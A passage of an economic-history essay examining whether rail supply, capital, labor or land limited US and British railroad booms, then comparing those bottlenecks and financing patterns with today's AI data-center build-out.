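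Some of those rails had to replace worn, unsafe track, and others may have sat in storage, which Kent's figures don't show. The mileage for single years is also uncertain. Even so, a railroad desperate for rails could have put off building a siding or patched a quiet branch line to last another year. The fall in building in 1872 is therefore weak evidence of a shortage.

### The boom of 1879 to 1882

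The best contemporary evidence of a shortage comes from the census. In *Statistics of the Iron and Steel Production of the United States*, Swank (1881) reported that American works could not meet the demand for iron and steel between June 1879 and May 1880, and that imports could not arrive fast enough "to meet the urgent wants of consumers." Kent found that the prices of pig iron and rails more than doubled between January 1878 and February 1880. Some railroads probably had to wait for rails in 1879–80.

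But the shortage didn't last. Prices peaked in February 1880, one to two years before production did. By 1882 the average price of steel rails had fallen 28 percent from its 1880 level, and railroads were building 73 percent more line. If rails had still been the limit, buyers would probably have bid the price up further.

Supply also responded quickly. Railroads used 51 percent more rails in 1880 than in 1879, while steel rails cost 40 percent more.

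51 ÷ 40 = about 1.3

A supply elasticity of 1.3 within a year is high for heavy industry. Supply could respond this much partly because imports resumed and partly because the depression had left equipment idle. Swank put the capacity of American blast furnaces at 19,248 tons of pig iron a day, or 7 million a year, but they made only 3.8 million tons in the census year. Many of the idle furnaces were probably old or expensive to run, and owners needed time to relight them, but the country clearly had enough furnaces to make more iron.

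Railroads also remained surprisingly choosy about their rails. According to Holley, the eleven Bessemer mills were regularly rolling 119 patterns in 27 weights in early 1881, which he considered an expensive nuisance. A mill has to stop and change its rolls to make a different pattern, so railroads could easily have gotten more rails by accepting a few standard patterns. They may have kept their own patterns out of habit, but a severe shortage should have pushed them to standardize.

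### The boom of 1886 and 1887

Rails did even less to hold back the boom that followed. New mileage more than quadrupled between 1885 and 1887, to 12,876 miles, the most in any year of the century. Mills more than doubled their output of steel rails, and imports supplied only about 6 percent of the total. The price rose from $28.50 to $37.08, which was still lower than in any year before 1884.

Imports also limited how far American mills could raise their prices. A railroad that couldn't get rails at home could order them from Britain and pay the $17 duty. In 1890, after the boom, rails were cheaper than in 1887 but railroads built less than half as much line, so demand must have fallen.

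### Complaints about iron before the Civil War

Reports of iron shortages were common well before these booms. In 1853 Scientific American's *The Iron Trade* repeated an estimate that the country's ironmakers faced nearly $300 million of demand, more than they could meet. The estimate came from a newspaper in Pittsburgh, an iron town, which had reason to be optimistic about demand. A few years later, Scientific American reported that American mills still made only about half the railroad iron the country needed each year.

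The network nevertheless grew to 30,626 miles by 1860, because British mills supplied much of the rest. Temin argues that American ironmakers were slow to adopt British methods because differences in fuel and other costs made them less profitable in America. They caught up after others improved those methods. For example, blowing heated air into a furnace could nearly double its output when it burned anthracite or coke. Low American output is therefore weak evidence that railroads couldn't get iron, since importing it was often cheaper.

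The economic historian Robert Fogel found in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) that rail-making used only a small share of American pig iron before 1860, because railroads imported many of their rails and mills made others from worn-out rails.

### How much of a mile's cost went on rails

Kent estimated that a mile of railroad cost about $50,000 in 1872, when iron and labor were both expensive. At 94.3 tons a mile, iron rails accounted for about $8,000 of that.

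94.3 × $85 = $8,016, or 16 percent of $50,000

A line across flat land with few bridges might have cost half as much, so rails would have been a larger share of its cost. The table shows both cases and, for simplicity, uses the same two construction costs in every year.

| Year and type of rail | Rails for one mile | Share of a $50,000 mile | Share of a $25,000 mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1872, iron | $8,000 | 16% | 32% |
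| 1872, steel | $10,600 | 21% | 42% |
| 1880, steel | $6,400 | 13% | 25% |
| 1887, steel | $3,500 | 7% | 14% |

Based on these shares, doubling the price of iron rails in 1872 would have raised the total cost of an average line by 16 percent and of a cheap line by 32 percent. A one-third increase in total cost would have kept some lines from being built, especially in the West, where there was little traffic to pay for them.

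Higher rail prices raised the cost of building a railroad only modestly. Between 1871 and 1872, the rise in iron rail prices added about $1,400 to the cost of a mile of track, and between 1879 and 1880 the rise in steel rail prices added $1,800. These increases were 3 to 4 percent of the total where a mile cost $50,000 to build, and 6 to 7 percent where it cost $25,000. The rise between 1885 and 1887 added about $800 a mile. Increases of this size could delay a marginal project, but they can't explain why building collapsed after each boom.

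### Money and the panics

Railroads had much more trouble raising money. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), the historian Richard White explains that the United States came out of the Civil War deeply in debt, and that even New York couldn't supply enough capital for the western lines. Their promoters looked to Europe, especially Germany. They issued bonds backed by their track, equipment, land grants and even future profits, but buyers might pay only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond.

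A railroad that sold its bonds at $75 had to promise $66,667 to raise the $50,000 it needed for a mile.

$50,000 ÷ 0.75 = $66,667

The extra debt was more than twice the cost of the iron rails. If the bonds paid 7 percent interest, the railroad owed $4,667 a year on each mile, or 9.3 percent of the money it had received. At a bond price of $80, the extra debt was still about one and a half times the cost of the rails.

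The scale of investment made the country vulnerable when lenders lost confidence. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts the private capital invested in the 1870s railroad boom at 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Kent estimated construction spending at about $300 million a year. Many of the lines from 1872 soon went bankrupt, and Kent wrote that their original investors might almost as well have thrown the money into the sea.

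The years after the panic of 1873 are the clearest test of whether a shortage of money or of rails limited railroad building. Between 1872 and 1875, the price of iron rails fell from $85 to $48, but new mileage fell by 71 percent. In 1877 iron rails cost $35, and railroads still built only 2,274 miles. According to Virginia Tech, owners and financiers had realized they had built too much. Between 1882 and 1885, the price of steel rails also fell, by 41 percent, while building fell by 74 percent.

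In the panic of 1893, companies with about 40,000 miles of line, roughly a quarter of the network, went bankrupt. Railroad building stayed low for several years even though rails cost less than they had in the 1880s. When the rail makers' pool collapsed in 1897 and prices fell by a third, railroads bought many more rails, but they laid most of them on existing lines.

Expensive rails added to the strain on capital. The rails that American railroads used in 1872, including those for repairs, cost about $116 million at that year's prices and would have cost about $65 million at 1875 prices. Cheaper rails would have let the same investors build more, so the limits set by rail costs and capital weren't entirely separate. But those investors had withdrawn by the time rail prices fell.

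### Workers and the trip to the end of the track

Labor cost more than rails. Kent thought that more than half of the $300 million a year went to workers, counting everyone from ore miners to the people who decorated the cars. Virginia Tech estimates that around 1870, expanding the network took about 10 percent of the country's non-farm labor and half the output of its metal industry.

Immigration kept workers from becoming a general bottleneck. It rose from about 153,000 people in 1878 to 730,000 in 1882, as railroad building boomed. Immigrants came for many other jobs too, but Kent found that immigration and new mileage rose and fell closely together. He also noted that the economy absorbed 850,000 immigrants within two years in the early 1870s without an obvious surplus of labor.

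Finding workers was harder on the first transcontinental line. American Heritage's *The Big Road* (2025) describes armies of men working in mountains and deserts. The Central Pacific, which built east from California, lost many of its early workers to the Nevada silver mines and came to rely mainly on Chinese laborers. Tunnel crews in the hard granite of the Sierra Nevada sometimes advanced only about a foot a day, and more rails would not have sped them up.

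Getting materials to the end of the track was another problem. The Central Pacific's rails came from the eastern states by sea, around Cape Horn or by way of Panama. The Union Pacific, building west from Omaha, depended on river steamboats until it gained a railroad connection to Chicago in 1867.

Even with a connection, each new mile took many carloads of material. If a tie weighed 150 pounds, the 2,640 ties for a mile weighed 177 tons, almost twice as much as the rails. The rails and ties together filled about 27 freight cars of 10 tons each. A crew laying three miles a day therefore needed about 80 cars of them daily, on a single track that also carried food, water and returning empty cars. With the materials already stockpiled, the Central Pacific laid ten miles in one day in April 1869.

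### Land and traffic

The government gave railroads enormous amounts of land, but most lines were built without it. *Railroads*, an encyclopedia article, reports that federal land grants and loans led directly to the construction of 18,738 miles of railroad, only 8 percent of what American companies built between 1860 and 1920. The grants mattered mainly in the West, where lenders doubted that a railroad could pay for itself.

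Lenders had good reason to doubt that the transcontinental railroads would make money. White says experienced railroad managers in the East saw at once that the lines had too little traffic to cover their costs. The companies expected to sell their land to settlers, but settlers could produce little to sell in much of Utah, Nevada and the western plains. Farther east, new farms produced so much that crop prices fell.

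This was less of a problem in the Midwest before the Civil War. Albert Fishlow's *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-Bellum Economy* (1965) found that railroads there generally built first where people had already settled, and that many lines earned reasonable returns early on. Railroads chose where to build partly based on the traffic they expected.

Investors could also be too pessimistic. In *The Union Pacific Railroad* (1960), Fogel estimated that during the 1870s the line earned about 12 percent a year on its construction cost, and that the return to the country as a whole was around 30 percent. By those estimates, the line was worth building, but private investors would not have paid for it without government help.

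### What the tariff cost the railroads

Supporters of the tariff on steel rails argued that it would make rails cheaper in the long run because American mills would learn from experience. If costs fell 20 percent each time a mill doubled its total output to date (an invented figure), a mill that began at $100 a ton would reach $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Without the tariff, the mill might never sell enough rails to reach those costs.

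Head (1994) tested this argument in *Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry*. He estimated how railroads' demand for rails responded to prices and how costs responded to experience, accounting for changes in each country's natural resources. He then simulated prices and output under free trade.

Head's *Data Appendix* measures American mills' experience by the total tonnage of steel rails they had made so far, and British mills' experience by their total output of steel. The price of an imported rail is the Liverpool price plus shipping and duty. The data on demand include railroads' revenue and dividends, the interest rate on their bonds, and how many miles they had added the year before.

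Head found that American mills learned a great deal, but the tariff still hurt railroads in both the short and the long run. The country as a whole made a fairly small gain, so the benefits to steelmakers and the Treasury must have slightly exceeded the railroads' losses.

This is good evidence that the tariff discouraged some building, though probably not much. Even if the full $28 duty had gone into the price, it would have added $2,600 per mile, which is 5 percent of the cost of a $50,000 mile or 11 percent of a $25,000 one. Congress could also have cut that cost at any time by lowering the duty, as it did in 1883.

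### Britain in the 1840s

Britain had its own railroad boom a generation earlier, without a larger foreign iron industry to rely on. In 1846, Parliament approved more than 4,500 miles of new line, about twice the length of the network in 1844. By the end of 1850, Britain had about 6,000 miles in operation.

Iron came under strain first, with the price of Scottish pig iron more than doubling between early 1844 and the spring of 1845. British ironmakers responded by raising output from about 1.2 million tons in 1843 to 2 million in 1847. Most British lines had two tracks, so a mile of line needed about 236 tons of rail if the rails weighed 75 pounds a yard.

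75 pounds × 1,760 yards × 4 rails ÷ 2,240 = 236 tons

Companies opened about 1,200 miles in 1848, the busiest year. The rails for those lines weighed about 280,000 tons, or 14 percent of a year's pig iron output, before counting losses in puddling and the iron supports that held the rails. This demand was heavy but not impossible to meet. At £10 a ton, the rails cost about £2,400 a mile, and a finished British line cost around £35,000 a mile. Doubling the price of rails would have added only 7 percent to the cost of a line.

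Labor came under strain next. In May 1847 about 257,000 people were working on lines under construction, roughly 40 per mile. Two years later there were only about 104,000, because companies had finished many lines and were starting few new ones.

The way companies raised money did the most damage. Investors paid a small deposit for their shares and promised the rest later, when the company called for it. Many promised more than they could pay, hoping to sell the shares at a profit first. Companies called for the money as construction got going, and in 1847 railroad spending reached about 7 percent of national income. Poor harvests meanwhile forced Britain to pay for imported grain in gold. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8 percent in October 1847, and credit became almost impossible to get.

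Companies eventually abandoned about a third of the mileage Parliament had approved during the boom. Iron was cheap again by then, as it would be in America after 1873.

### Whether steel made the 1880s possible

There is a stronger case that steel shaped the expansion of the 1880s, when American railroads added about 70,400 miles. With rails weighing 60 pounds a yard, those lines needed an average of 660,000 tons of rails a year. By 1890 the whole network reached about 163,600 miles. If all of it had used iron rails that needed replacing every 13 years, replacements would have taken another 1.2 million tons a year.

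660,000 + 1,190,000 = 1.85 million tons a year

That is more than twice as much iron rail as American mills had ever made in a year. The mills could have re-rolled old rails for much of the replacement work, and Britain could have supplied more, but prices would almost certainly have risen. If iron rails had returned to their 1872 price of $85, a new mile would have cost about $5,200 more than it did with steel at $30. That is 10 percent of the cost of a $50,000 mile and 21 percent of the cost of a $25,000 one.

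Cheap steel probably made the railroad network of 1890 larger, especially in the West. But railroads built about 24,000 miles between 1869 and 1872 with iron rails at $70 to $85 a ton, so they could have kept expanding without cheap steel.

Railroads also helped make iron and steel cheaper by bringing together ore and coal that lay up to a thousand miles apart. Taussig describes how a railroad opened the Mesabi iron range in Minnesota in 1892. The range shipped 600,000 tons of ore the next year and three times as much in 1894, during a depression.

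Steel mattered more for how much each mile could carry. *Rail-Sections*, an engineers' paper given at Scranton, reports that tonnage on the leading lines had risen greatly since 1876 and notes heavier wheel loads and higher speeds. Iron rails wore out quickly under such traffic. To take an invented example, a single-track line that could handle 20 freight trains a day, each carrying 200 tons, could move 4,000 tons a day. If steel rails let each train carry 600 tons, the line could move 12,000 tons a day, as much as three tracks with the old trains.

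Fishlow later studied why American railroads became so much more productive before 1910. He found that steel rails, and the heavier engines and cars that ran on them, saved far more money than air brakes and automatic couplers did. A railroad that replaced iron rails with steel could carry much more freight without opening any new line, so mileage alone doesn't measure this gain.

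## How far the railroad comparison fits AI

Most people who compare AI with the railroads focus on money rather than physical construction. The journalist Derek Thompson sees both as enormously expensive technologies on which the whole economy came to depend. When the railroads faltered, so did the rest of the economy, and Thompson notes that AI-related shares produced 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns between November 2022 and late 2025. The columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2025) also finds "extraordinary parallels" in *AI’s Future May Be Written in Railroads’ Past*, writing that railways shrank physical space and digital technology opened up cyberspace.

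Ahamed makes the most specific case, about how competition pushes companies to borrow. Jay Cooke, the best-known American banker of his day, promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a second line to the west coast, but had raised $14 million by early 1873. He kept the project going with his depositors' money until his bank failed that September, and within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Ahamed thinks AI companies may also know that together they are investing too much, but each still spends heavily because the prize is so large.

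Thompson points out that the government backed the first transcontinental railroad with loans and land, whereas rich technology companies paid for most of the early AI build-out with their own cash. That difference has shrunk as the companies have borrowed more. In 2025 Thompson was convinced that AI was becoming an enormous bubble, but by March 2026 the rise of AI agents was starting to change his mind, according to The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026).

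Critics of the comparison mostly object that AI hardware doesn't last. The analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote, "These are not railroads" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today*, Charles Hugh Smith (2026) accepts that both booms attracted reckless money. But he argues that railroads cut the cost of transport immediately and their tracks stayed useful for decades, while the benefits of AI are unclear and may even be negative. His point about benefits is weaker than his point about durability. Many of Anthropic's customers could have left at short notice, yet its customers together paid it twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so they presumably got something for their money.

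### Rails, power equipment and EUV tools

Comparing bottlenecks requires different evidence from comparing bubbles. The table compares rails, power equipment and ASML's EUV tools on the features that determine how long a shortage lasts.

| Feature | Rails | Power equipment | EUV tools | Closer to rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Eleven American Bessemer mills in 1881, plus iron mills and British mills | Three main makers of large turbines, others for engines and fuel cells | One | Power equipment |
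| Imports | About 42% of American supply in 1871 | About 80% of large transformers | All from ASML in the Netherlands | Transformers |
| Inferior substitute | Iron rails | Engines, small turbines, fuel cells | Older chip factories | Power equipment |
| Growth in capacity | Steel rail output doubled from 1885 to 1887 | World turbine capacity up about 30% by 2030 | Number of tools up about 25% a year to 2028 | Neither |
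| Share of project cost | 7–21% | 5–10% for a power plant | 2–3% | Power equipment |
| Control | Patents that owners licensed | Skill in casting turbine blades | Know-how spread over thousands of suppliers | Small generators |

Imports helped American railroads because Britain's iron industry was more than three times the size of America's and could divert some of its output. AI companies have no similar reserve of large turbines or EUV tools, because the manufacturers already sell to the whole world and their order books are nearly full. Electrical transformers are more like rails, since foreign factories supply most of the large ones and American tariffs make them more expensive.

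The best reason to compare power equipment with rails is that both have workable substitutes. Iron rails wore out sooner than steel ones, but trains could still run on them. A data center can likewise get its power from piston engines, and the extra cost is small compared with the rent on its chips. Chips made without EUV tools are a poorer substitute for those made with them, because both need the same scarce memory.

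Rails were expensive enough that some railroad companies would have delayed building if the price had doubled, but almost nobody would cancel a data center because EUV tools had doubled in price. A higher price therefore does little to ease a shortage of the tools by reducing demand, and buyers have to wait until ASML can make more. Demand for power plants is somewhat more sensitive to price than demand for EUV tools, but much less sensitive than demand for rails was.

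The patents on Bessemer steel were also a much weaker barrier than ASML's know-how. An EUV tool makes chips, so its counterpart is the Bessemer converter rather than the rail. A steelmaker of the 1860s could buy a licence that came with plans and training. Even with plans, another company couldn't build EUV tools in a few years, because it would also need Zeiss's mirrors, Cymer's light sources and the people who make them work.

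Chips resemble rails more than electricity does in that they are easier to transport. Ships carried British rails to American ports, and aircraft can carry chips to any data center with power. A spare power plant in one region is of little use to a data center in another unless transmission lines connect them. The history of rails therefore supports optimism about generating equipment, particularly small generators, but is less informative about grid connections and tells us very little about EUV tools.

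### Shares of the economy

Estimates of American spending on railroads vary widely because they cover different years and sometimes measure different things. The table gives annual investment as a share of US GDP. The averages for the historical booms come from the March 2026 draft of a study of AI finance by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School.

| Build-out | Years | Share of GDP | What it counts |
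|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% on average | Railroad investment |
| Railroads | Early 1870s | Nearly 5% or 6% at the peak | Railroad capital spending |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% on average | Investment in electrification |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% on average | Highway construction |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% on average | Telecom investment |
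| AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | Data center construction, networks and above-trend spending on computers |
| AI | 2026, forecast | About 2% | Hyperscalers' capital spending on AI |
| AI | 2025–2032, forecast | 3.6% on average | Chips, buildings and power infrastructure |

Ahamed gives the lower peak for railroads, $400 million a year. The higher one comes from a Bloomberg column by Justin Fox, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Fox combined a 1960 history of railroad capital with modern GDP estimates. He also found an average of 2.4 percent of GDP for the 1870s and 1880s, followed by a drop to 0.3 percent after the panic of 1893.

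Some figures for railroads are much larger. From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* suggests "10–20 percent of GDP in some peak years", but it offers this as a measure of railroads' share of private investment, which is much smaller than GDP. If investment were a fifth of GDP (a round number for illustration) and railroads took a quarter of it, railroad investment would be 5 percent of GDP, close to Ahamed's peak.

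The lowest AI figure comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). To separate AI from ordinary computing, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributed everything above it to AI. The estimate leaves out power plants, as well as AI chips that companies bought instead of ordinary servers. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*, part of the World Development Report 2026, gives the 2 percent forecast and describes it as similar to railroad spending in the 1860s.

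If the 3.6 percent forecast is right, the AI boom would be larger than the railroad boom, averaged over the whole period. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) forecasts that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt and spend $10.3 trillion in total.

183 × $41 billion = $7.5 trillion

The other $2.8 trillion would go into projects that open after 2032. Without that spending, the average falls to about 2.6 percent of GDP, slightly above the railroads' 2.4 percent. Many planned projects never get built, so AI's lead over the railroads is uncertain. But 183 GW is not an extreme forecast, since SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 235 GW of new American data centers between 2026 and 2030 alone.

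Railroads and AI data centers also strain the economy very differently, even at the same share of GDP. Around 1870, railroad expansion took about a tenth of America's non-farm workers. Data center sites in 2030 would need about 350,000 people, roughly 0.2 percent of today's workforce, because most of the money buys equipment. This is one reason to expect specialized factory capacity to limit AI before construction labor does.

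### Who earns the profit from scarcity

A shortage makes an input worth more than it costs to produce, but the supplier earns the difference only if it charges the higher price. American rail makers did charge more, with help from the tariff and from pools that restricted supply. When a pool collapsed in 1897, the price of steel rails fell by $9.25 a ton, and part of that $9.25 had probably been profit from the restriction.

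Memory makers have gained even more from scarcity. Their DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent in a year, while shipments rose only 4 percent.

$200 billion ÷ 4.69 × 1.04 = $44 billion

The same shipments would have brought in about $44 billion at the previous year's average price. Higher prices and a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory account for the other $156 billion. Nvidia also charges far more than its products cost to make. In one quarter, it sold $115.8 billion of products that cost about $29 billion to make, a gross margin of 75 percent. Nvidia would earn part of that margin through good design and software even without a shortage.

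ASML has a stronger monopoly than the rail makers had, but has exploited it much less. Much of the rise in its prices reflects faster and more accurate tools. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, one tool can print the chips for 0.29 GW in a year, and that much computing rents for about $2.9 billion a year. ASML can't capture all of that revenue, because the chips also need memory, factories and buildings, but it could probably charge much more than it does. It has only a few large customers and will still need them after the boom, which may explain its restraint.

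TSMC has also kept its prices below what buyers would pay, so part of the profit from scarce wafers goes to Nvidia, which ordered early, and to companies that already own chips. Who gets the profit affects how quickly the shortage ends. High rail prices gave the mills money to expand and newcomers a reason to enter, and memory makers are now using their profits to expand too. But Nvidia can't build an EUV tool with its profits. It would have to pay ASML or the chip factories to expand faster, and they would have to agree.

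A government's options also depend on the source of a supplier's power. Congress could make rails cheaper by cutting the import duty, as it did in 1883. Cutting a tariff can help with transformers, but it can't create a second supplier of EUV tools.

Railroads and AI companies may also differ in how much they can charge their customers. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues that railroads couldn't capture most of the wealth they created. They charged by weight and distance, couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and rarely went into farming themselves. A hyperscaler, he writes, can see which AI applications are growing and launch its own versions, and it earns more whenever a customer's use grows.

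However, railroads did exploit customers who had no alternative. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) describes short trips from single-line towns that cost up to twice as much per unit of weight as longer trips on routes with competition. Congress created a regulator in 1887, but Kshirsagar says its limits took nearly two decades to become effective. Competition gives AI customers some protection, because rival companies and open models have driven down the price of AI output. Kshirsagar's argument would be stronger if only one or two providers survived.

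### What a bust would leave behind

Investors lost heavily in the railroad, electricity and telecom busts, but the infrastructure they had funded stayed in use. When telecom companies collapsed in 2002, only 2.7 percent of fiber-optic lines were in use, but much of the fiber later carried growing internet traffic. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave anything comparable. He argues that a data center full of two-year-old H100s would be of little use to a newcomer in a bust, because the hyperscalers would have much better chips.

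In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. His evidence includes an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavy use wears chips out in one to two years. The investor Michael Burry has made a similar charge, estimating that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

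Whether a data center pays for itself depends largely on how long its chips last. Van Nieuwerburgh prices the computing equipment for a 200 MW campus at $5.6 billion. Cooling and losses leave about 167 MW of that for critical IT power, so the equipment costs about $34 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

| Useful life of the equipment | Cost per gigawatt, per year | Left from $10 billion of rent |
|---|---|---|
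| 3 years | $11.2 billion | –$1.2 billion |
| 6 years | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion |

The evidence from 2026 favors the longer estimate of chip life. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that claim. Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that H100 rents had fallen to $2.10 an hour, barely above the chips' running cost. But Patel puts the full cost of an H100, including its purchase, at $1.40 an hour over five years, so $2.10 still left a good profit. Old chips then sold out, and their rents rose.

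High rents during a shortage don't prove that old chips would keep their value in a bust. Kshirsagar expects owners to scrap old chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. That reasoning is strongest when power is scarce, but a bust would leave plenty of power and floor space idle. An owner would then keep an old chip as long as running it cost less than buying and running a new one to do the same work.

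Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old chip costs $0.30 to run per unit of computing, while the full cost on a new chip is $1.00. If the full cost on new chips halves every two years, the old chip is worth running for about another three and a half years. That period would be shorter if Nvidia responded to the bust by cutting its prices. Startups could use cheap old chips to run existing models, though probably not to train models that compete with the best.

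Railroads were less durable than the critics suggest. In The Ringer's *Plain History* (2025), White says the first transcontinental lines became known as "streaks of rust" and needed rebuilding by the early twentieth century. On the busiest stretches, an iron rail might last only a year or two, about the lifespan Kshirsagar gives for a chip. The graded roadbed and the route lasted much longer, and a new owner could lay better rails on them. Their closest counterparts in a data center are the building and its grid connection.

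The important difference is that railroads put a larger share of their money into parts that last. Iron rails, which wore out, were 16 percent of the cost of an average mile in 1872, whereas short-lived computing equipment is about 68 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. A failed railroad therefore left its next owner with far more of the original investment than a failed AI campus would. The remaining third of AI spending is still large. If the whole build-out takes 3.6 percent of GDP a year, buildings and power infrastructure would take about 1.2 percent, slightly more than the electrification boom of 1905 to 1925. Power plants outside the campuses would add to that.

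Much of the infrastructure built for AI could be useful to others. A gas plant or transformer can serve homes and factories for decades if the grid can carry its power to them. A gigawatt connection in a remote part of Texas may have few other customers, just as some western railroads crossed land with little to ship. Buildings are less certain to keep their value. Ordinary server racks used 5 to 10 kilowatts and AI racks now use well over 100, so many older data centers would need expensive changes to house AI racks. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that today's buildings could face the same problem with later chips.

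Lenders would own many of these assets after a bust. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, a higher share than the railroads, whose builders raised about three-quarters of their money from bonds. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year lease, but it must then make up the difference if the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Hyperion's bondholders are therefore better protected than Jay Cooke's were, as long as Meta can pay.
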